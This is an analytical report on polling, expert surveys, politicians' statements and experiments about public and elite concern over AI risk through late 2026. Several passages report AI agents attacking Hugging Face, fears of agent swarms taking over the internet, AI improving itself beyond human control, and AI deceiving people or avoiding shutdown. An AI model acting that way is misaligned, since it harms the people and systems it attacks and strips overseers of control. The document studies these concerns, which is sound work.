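Pew's question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to it. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, the share was 43%. MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% around the start of December 2024. So this fear declined for about twenty months while AI was improving quickly.

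YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction had grown again since March of that year, but that fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. The two fears can therefore move in opposite directions, which is some evidence that people who say they fear extinction aren't just expressing a worry about work.

Some other extinction threats worried people more than AI did. In another 2023 poll, YouGov found at least four other possible causes that concerned more Americans. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults could pick up to three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

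These answers may not come from settled beliefs. In a YouGov poll in early 2026, 41% were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. That group should include everyone who fears either AI or nuclear weapons, yet it was smaller than the 46% who had worried about AI alone in 2023. Opinion may have changed between the polls. Or many people may have no fixed view about extinction, and naming a particular threat may make it seem more real to them.

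### Three polls from September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found 73% concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. That total is 27 points higher than YouGov's in April 2023, but YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, and a person can easily worry that AI could potentially threaten survival without worrying much that it will end humanity. The events of the summer may also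 have raised the total, but the two polls don't measure by how much.

Wording greatly affects answers even to general questions. Quinnipiac University Poll (March 2026) found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 52% in Pew's survey three months later. Quinnipiac asked about excitement separately, and 35% were excited, so at least 15% were both concerned and excited. Pew let people choose "equally concerned and excited", and 37% did. A campaigner could quote the 80% and an AI company the 52% to describe much the same public.

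The third poll is from AP-NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In February, before the attack, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought the pace was too fast. Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16% did, so the two results are not fully comparable. Still, neither this question nor Quinnipiac's on daily life suggests that the public as a whole changed its mind over the summer, though fear of losing control could have grown without affecting either answer.

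### Jobs and robots

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He then brings up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". If a pollster asked him only whether he is concerned about AI, a yes could refer to losing his job or to robots killing people.

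When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The first group would have good reason to support laws against criminals and hostile governments using AI, but such laws could still leave a company free to build a system that nobody can control.

Worry about jobs also seems to explain some of the support for restrictions. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults in March 2026 and found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

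Many people will still agree with something close to the view of AI as a rival if a pollster describes it to them. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it, and 58% said they opposed companies building it, which is the main project of the leading AI companies.

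Some respondents had probably never considered the question before. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, just under half of Americans could correctly say how well AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew what it can do to avoid being shut down. But people who knew more about AI were more likely to think its risks were a good reason not to develop it, so ignorance can't be the main source of the opposition.

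### Where AI ranks

AI ranks low whenever it is polled against other issues. The evidence includes Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a June survey by Echelon Insights (2026), an NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

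| Poll | People asked | Choice offered | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | Top priority for Congress | 1% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Top two issues | 6% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Voters | Two biggest issues | 4% |
| NBC, October 2026 | Voters | Most important issue | 3% (AI data centres) |
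| Cygnal, November 2026 | Voters, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |

Letting people answer in their own words helps only a little. When AP-NORC did this in December 2025, AI did not make the top ten, where taxes came last with 13%.

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct were slightly more likely than other voters to put AI among their top two issues (about 7% compared with about 5%). Overall, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% of all voters who did both.

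If another 10% of voters came to expect extinction and ranked AI the way current believers do, the share of voters with AI among their top two issues would grow by less than one percentage point, even allowing for rounding. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to put pressure on Congress just by convincing more people that the danger is real. The increase would be larger if new believers were more alarmed than current ones, perhaps because an incident had convinced them.

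People may not rank AI highly because they can't see how their vote would affect it. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A voter who fears AI but thinks neither party would handle it better than the other has more reason to vote on another issue, such as grocery prices.

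Senior congressional staff knew that AI ranked low among voters' concerns. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

### The November 2026 midterms

Voters did act against data centres, the huge buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI. In November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

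CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This result and Cygnal's 1% can both be true, because a person can call data centres a major factor when a pollster brings them up and still name prices when asked what drove her vote. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area, but they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

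It is hard to tell whether the issue decided any seats in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it went to press had favoured rapid AI development. But Republicans did badly in general and were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so many of the losers would have had such records even if no voter cared about AI. A better test would compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats. As evidence on the other side, Reason mentions that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, leaving Democrats with little to distinguish them.

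These votes also had little to do with losing control of AI. Reason attributes them mainly to fear of higher electricity prices, and participants in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" or worried about surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. People who feel this way might listen to an argument about AI takeover, but a ban on a local data centre does not show that they have accepted one.

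Even so, the campaign against data centres is encouraging for people who want rules on AI. According to Reason, data centres were barely an issue in 2025. Mamo noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had become more sceptical of them as the election approached, though he had not seen their private polling. If he was right that they were responding to voters, an issue that few people rank first can still change what politicians do, at least when nearly everyone who cares about it is on the same side.

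### What people would give up

Large majorities say they would accept slower progress in return for safety. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a similar attitude in a poll from the year before, in which 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. However, the alternative in that poll was to build it quickly and accept mistakes, which few people would find attractive.

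These answers are weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than they seem. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they see a slowdown as a benefit. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would pay $200 a year in extra taxes for inspections, or accept a lower pension because AI companies' shares had fallen.

Support is also much weaker for the international cooperation that the most demanding plans require. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and 51% chose to coordinate while 49% chose to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. A president who proposed a treaty with China would therefore start with the public divided along party lines, even though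 both parties' voters want AI kept under human control. The question did not mention a danger that one country can't deal with alone, and arguing that AI poses one might change some minds.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 50% in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea.

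China was not among the 25 countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, so its Chinese respondents were probably richer, more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The gap between the two countries on AI risk could be much smaller, because a person can like the AI in her phone and still fear a superintelligence. If the Chinese public is this content, though, the government's reasons for agreeing to a slowdown would have to come mostly from its leaders and scientists.

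### Whether concern grows steadily

It is hard to find a measure of American concern about AI that has grown steadily for more than a couple of years. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run surveys on AI are rare, so most of the evidence comes from a few questions asked by a few organisations. In Pew's surveys, concern jumped once and stayed at the higher level. On YouGov's question about extinction, concern fell for well over a year and then rose. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm them in daily life grew quickly up to March 2026 and then stopped growing.

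Pew's total never fell back after 2023. If each shock raises concern and little of the increase fades, a few more shocks could take it very high. But concern would then rise in jumps rather than gradually, and the shocks would have to come before dangerous AI arrives. Concern can also fade while the technology keeps improving, as fear of extinction did after 2023.

Concern has grown most steadily among adults under 30. It rose by eight points in each of the last two years, and at that rate it would reach 71% in 2028. But this age group is only about a fifth of American adults, so that increase would add about three points to the national figure.

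## What scientists, company leaders and politicians say they believe

The heads of several leading AI companies have said since at least 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity, but they have kept building it. This suggests that seeing AI as a possible rival to human control is not enough to make powerful people slow down. AI researchers as a group hardly changed their estimates of the danger between 2016 and 2023. The American government has restrained AI companies more than one would expect from the president's statements.

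### Researchers' estimates of the danger

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay on slowing AI down, also leads the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals. Of the people contacted, 15% took part, which is normal for a large survey of experts. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds that most groups responded at similar rates. But nobody knows what the other 85% think, so researchers who worry about AI could still have been more likely to answer. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, according to its *FAQ*.

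Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked AI researchers to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median was 5% in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, and 5% again in 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the date by which researchers gave such AI a 50% chance of being possible moved from 2060 to 2047, yet their mean estimate of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. This counts against the idea that concern grows automatically as AI improves.

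These estimates are rough. Respondents gave the same 5% median for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but another randomly chosen group gave 10% for this happening because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction-level risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

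More recent estimates come from a panel of specialists who answer questions every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's members estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives similar estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

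| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, given AI that beats people at every task | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
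| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts of 2026 were no more worried than those of 2022, although the two groups had different members. The panel's question counts only deaths, so it excludes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, but the researchers' survey also covers permanent loss of power.

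The panel's figures suggest how experts' concern could grow gradually. Its estimates of the risk by 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring anything in between, someone who accepts both estimates and gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 4%. If a run of impressive models raises that chance to 75%, her estimate should double to 8%. It can't go above 10%, however fast AI improves, unless she also changes her mind about how dangerous very capable AI is.

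Some panel members may already have reason to make the smaller change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey covering April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals at desk work in about 2050, if it does so this century. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Both surveys ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

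### Experts and the public

Experts are much less worried than the public about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,013 authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences in 2024. Only 15% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of American adults. About 13% of the 7,933 people Pew emailed responded, and the conferences included trade shows, where some of the speakers presumably have jobs selling AI.

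Although these experts were enthusiastic about AI, 56% told Pew they worried more about too little regulation than too much, as did about six in ten members of the public. Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

Experts also expect AI to have larger effects than the public does, both good and bad. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible effects of AI. The experts thought the effects more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and they gave risk less weight when judging an effect's overall value. Yet on the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, compared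 with 35% for the public. The experts thought that such an event, if it came, had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. In Grace's survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Thinking about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

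Researchers closer to the work of automating AI research seem more alarmed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. The fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17 interviews, and only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. The sample is small and was not chosen to represent the field.

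Researchers who accept that alignment is a problem may not want to put it ahead of other work or slow AI progress. In Grace's survey, 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority. But respondents did not generally think that working on alignment now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and slightly more of them wanted faster progress (38%) than slower (35%). These answers fit the view that AI is a powerful product with serious flaws that engineers should fix.

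In the mid-2010s, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both played down the danger of AI, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same line of research, puts it below 0.01%. All three understand the technology extremely well, so technical knowledge alone is unlikely to bring the rest of the field to agree.

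### What company leaders and staff have signed

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any specific action or deadline.

Staff organised a longer statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning the most advanced AI (Nolan, *More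 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a group that works on AI legislation, told Nolan that those he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of one later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the idea in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it put the need to slow down "at some point in the future". OpenAI employees who signed therefore took little risk of angering the company.

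Amodei went further on 12 September. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that an Anthropic employee had quit over safety days before, so pressure from staff may have affected the timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a fanatical group. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

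He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

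Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step does not slow anything by itself, but it would help others check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies, and it would limit how fast AI can take over the work of building better AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and taken other first steps towards following the plan voluntarily. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

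### Who backed Amodei and who objected

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that other company leaders, including Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, supported the September call within two days. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Quartz had already described Amodei's January warning about AI as partly an attempt to position himself.

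How self-serving the plan is depends partly on whom it would burden. A rich company can afford risk assessments and audits more easily than a small rival, so requiring them could well protect Anthropic from competition. A compulsory wait would probably hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. A leading company that wanted only protection would have little reason to propose one. But Amodei also rejects a pause, the measure most likely to threaten Anthropic's business.

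The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. This is a good objection, given that *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10–25%.

Amodei's policy position changed a lot, but he seems to have kept the same basic picture of AI. He had signed the 2023 statement, so he already thought that AI might cause extinction. He explains that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This supports the view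 that gradual change can be enough to alter what leaders propose, at least if they already accept that AI could escape human control.

### What companies have given up

Company leaders have sometimes given up computing time and possible sales because of risks from their AI systems. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, and the company shut down the unreleased system involved. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for a time because of what it could do to other people's software. These decisions are better evidence of concern than signing a public statement. But both followed something specific that a system had done, so they do not show that either company would slow down because of a danger still a year away.

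OpenAI had also promised to pause development if a system reached the "critical" level of risk in its own safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July attack might have reached that level, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Such a promise is hard to enforce if the company that made it also decides whether the condition has been met.

Anthropic's most expensive known stand was on a different issue. It refused to let the American military use its technology for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Meanwhile, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.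 If they did, Anthropic's refusal would have harmed the company without stopping the military from getting what it wanted.

### Politicians in Washington, London and Beijing

Politicians' beliefs are harder to find out, because few politicians answer surveys and they choose their public statements partly for voters. In July 2026, the advocate counted only about three members of Congress who would push for safety at some sacrifice. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. A backbench MP or a member of the House of Lords can support such a campaign without having to decide which companies lose money or which projects stop.

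President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, the Associated Press reported in Fortune. Even so, his government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Amodei writes that the White House has since published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports measures similar to his own plan for evaluators inside companies. During a state visit in September, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

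Experts had not expected governments to intervene so soon. The median expert on the panel that closed on 10 June 2026 gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. The order against Anthropic came two days later. It did not strictly count as such a restriction, because the models were already on sale, but it was very close to one.

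None of this means that Trump or his officials have come to see AI differently, because a government that sees AI mainly as a weapon also has good reason to inspect the companies that make it and to keep a telephone line open to its rival. The 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the summits and safety institutes that followed the alarm of 2023 as evidence that fear of losing control of AI drives government policy. That is plausible for some governments. But the paper also concedes that greater concern does not necessarily change policy, and several governments moved away from safety in early 2025 while AI kept improving.

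Chinese leaders have made a few agreements that suggest some worry about control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The planned hotline is another example. Neither would slow Chinese AI, and a hotline is mostly useful after something has gone wrong. Some of China's leading scientists have gone further. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement with Bengio and Hinton. It called for limits that no AI should cross, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. If the Chinese government adopted that limit, its policy would have much in common with Amodei's plan, but the scientists' support for the limit is weak evidence that the government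 will adopt it.

### How people can fear AI and still build it

Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he says he is taking part in the AI race because it would happen without him. Many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" seem to think the same way. They wrote that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone.

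An example with invented numbers shows how someone can consistently warn about AI and keep building it. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25%, and that it would be 26% if his company dropped out, because less careful rivals would take over its customers and staff. If an alarming incident then doubles both figures, to 50% and 52%, he has even more reason to stay, because quitting would now add two percentage points of risk instead of one. Suppose he also thinks the risk would fall to 10% if every company slowed down together. He should then sign a letter calling for a joint slowdown, and keep building until it happens.

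So making company leaders more afraid may not change what they do. The decision of the leader in the example depends on how much his company changes the risk, which is much harder to measure than how dangerous AI is. The companies can't all be more careful than the average of their rivals, though each leader may think his is. A company that builds better AI also pushes the others to hurry. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic has reduced the overall risk by setting an example that others follow. If the effect of speeding up rivals were two percentage points larger than the leader in the example assumed, the risk would be 25% with his company and 24% without it, and he should quit. He would lose a lot of money and status if he believed the higher estimate and quit.

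The United States and China are in a different position, because each could stop all its own companies at once and greatly reduce the number of dangerous projects worldwide. Greater fear could therefore directly change what governments decide, as it does in Grace's game and as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues. Company leaders could help by telling presidents and legislators, in private as well as in public, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and by accepting binding rules even when those rules would make them lose their lead.

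## Experiments on changing people's minds about AI risk

Reading a few warnings can make people somewhat more worried about AI, but it has much less effect on which policies they support or what they do. Polls can't establish these effects, because people who have seen many warnings may differ from everyone else in other ways. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees which message, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the message.

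Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants, mostly Americans and some British, came from a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content rather than tone.

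The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the third, larger experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. So a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one is still possible. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms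 than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that these results do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, but an official with time to draft only one bill has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about policies and a petition, though their article focuses on beliefs about risk. They did not survey people again later to see whether the effects lasted.

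### Policies and petitions

The best evidence about policy and action comes from an experiment on jobs, not extinction. In the preregistered study *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Everyone outside the control group read a statement by an imaginary politician. The optimistic version promised to promote AI and automation, the pessimistic one to protect workers from them, and the balanced one to do both. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the differences from that group in percentage points.

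| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to act, but it hardly affected what they wanted done. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The exception was taxing robots, which had clearly more support among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one. A warning may add little political will if it leaves people without a particular solution to support.

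Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's readiness to mobilise. This holds for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to a campaigner's warning, made no significant difference. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when given the link at the end.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views. Most of the effect had probably faded, but a lasting difference of three points could easily have gone unnoticed, since each group had only about 750 people if participants were spread evenly. Donald Trump's election win and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have affected the answers.

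Telling people that the danger is close does not seem to help much either. According to ScienceBlog, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and told some of them that AI might transform work by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading any of the forecasts made people more concerned about job losses, but that the earlier dates generally had no more effect than the later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

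However, most participants did not change their minds about when automation would affect them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people treat forecasts than about what they would do if they believed one. Its results also fit Zhang's earlier work. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang warned people about automation and found no increase in support for policies to prepare workers.

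### Using AI instead of reading about it

Using an AI product can make people less worried about AI. In a July 2023 experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a complicated text. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, and the researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT. That half were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than the others to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs.

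This effect is about as large as that of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, but in the opposite direction. It could help explain why Pew's measure of concern has stayed flat since 2023 while AI has spread. However, concern has grown most among Americans under 30, who presumably use AI more than older Americans do, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the tasks, so nobody knows how long the reassurance lasted.

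What people see AI do probably affects their attitudes a lot. A chatbot that tidies up an email gives its user little reason for fear, and the ChatGPT of 2023 could not do much by itself. This result is therefore compatible with Seth Herd's prediction that people will become alarmed when they meet AI agents with their own plans. Haslberger and colleagues also cite a Spanish experiment in which information about the risks of new technology raised support for slowing it down, but not for compensating the people it harmed. In another experiment, cited by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. These results are mildly encouraging for people who want to slow AI down, because information about technology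 seems able to influence support for that kind of policy.

### Hearing the whole argument

People who read five headlines about extinction may learn that somebody is worried without getting a reason to agree. At an event at Harvard in March 2026, the audience heard the argument discussed for over an hour. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

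About six in ten people did not change their estimate. The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The event had no comparison group, Soares was one of the study's two authors, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. The newcomers were also atypical, because they arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's in the room. Someone who starts at 1% might react very differently. The study ended with the event, so it didn't measure whether anyone was still more worried a month later or had written to a politician.

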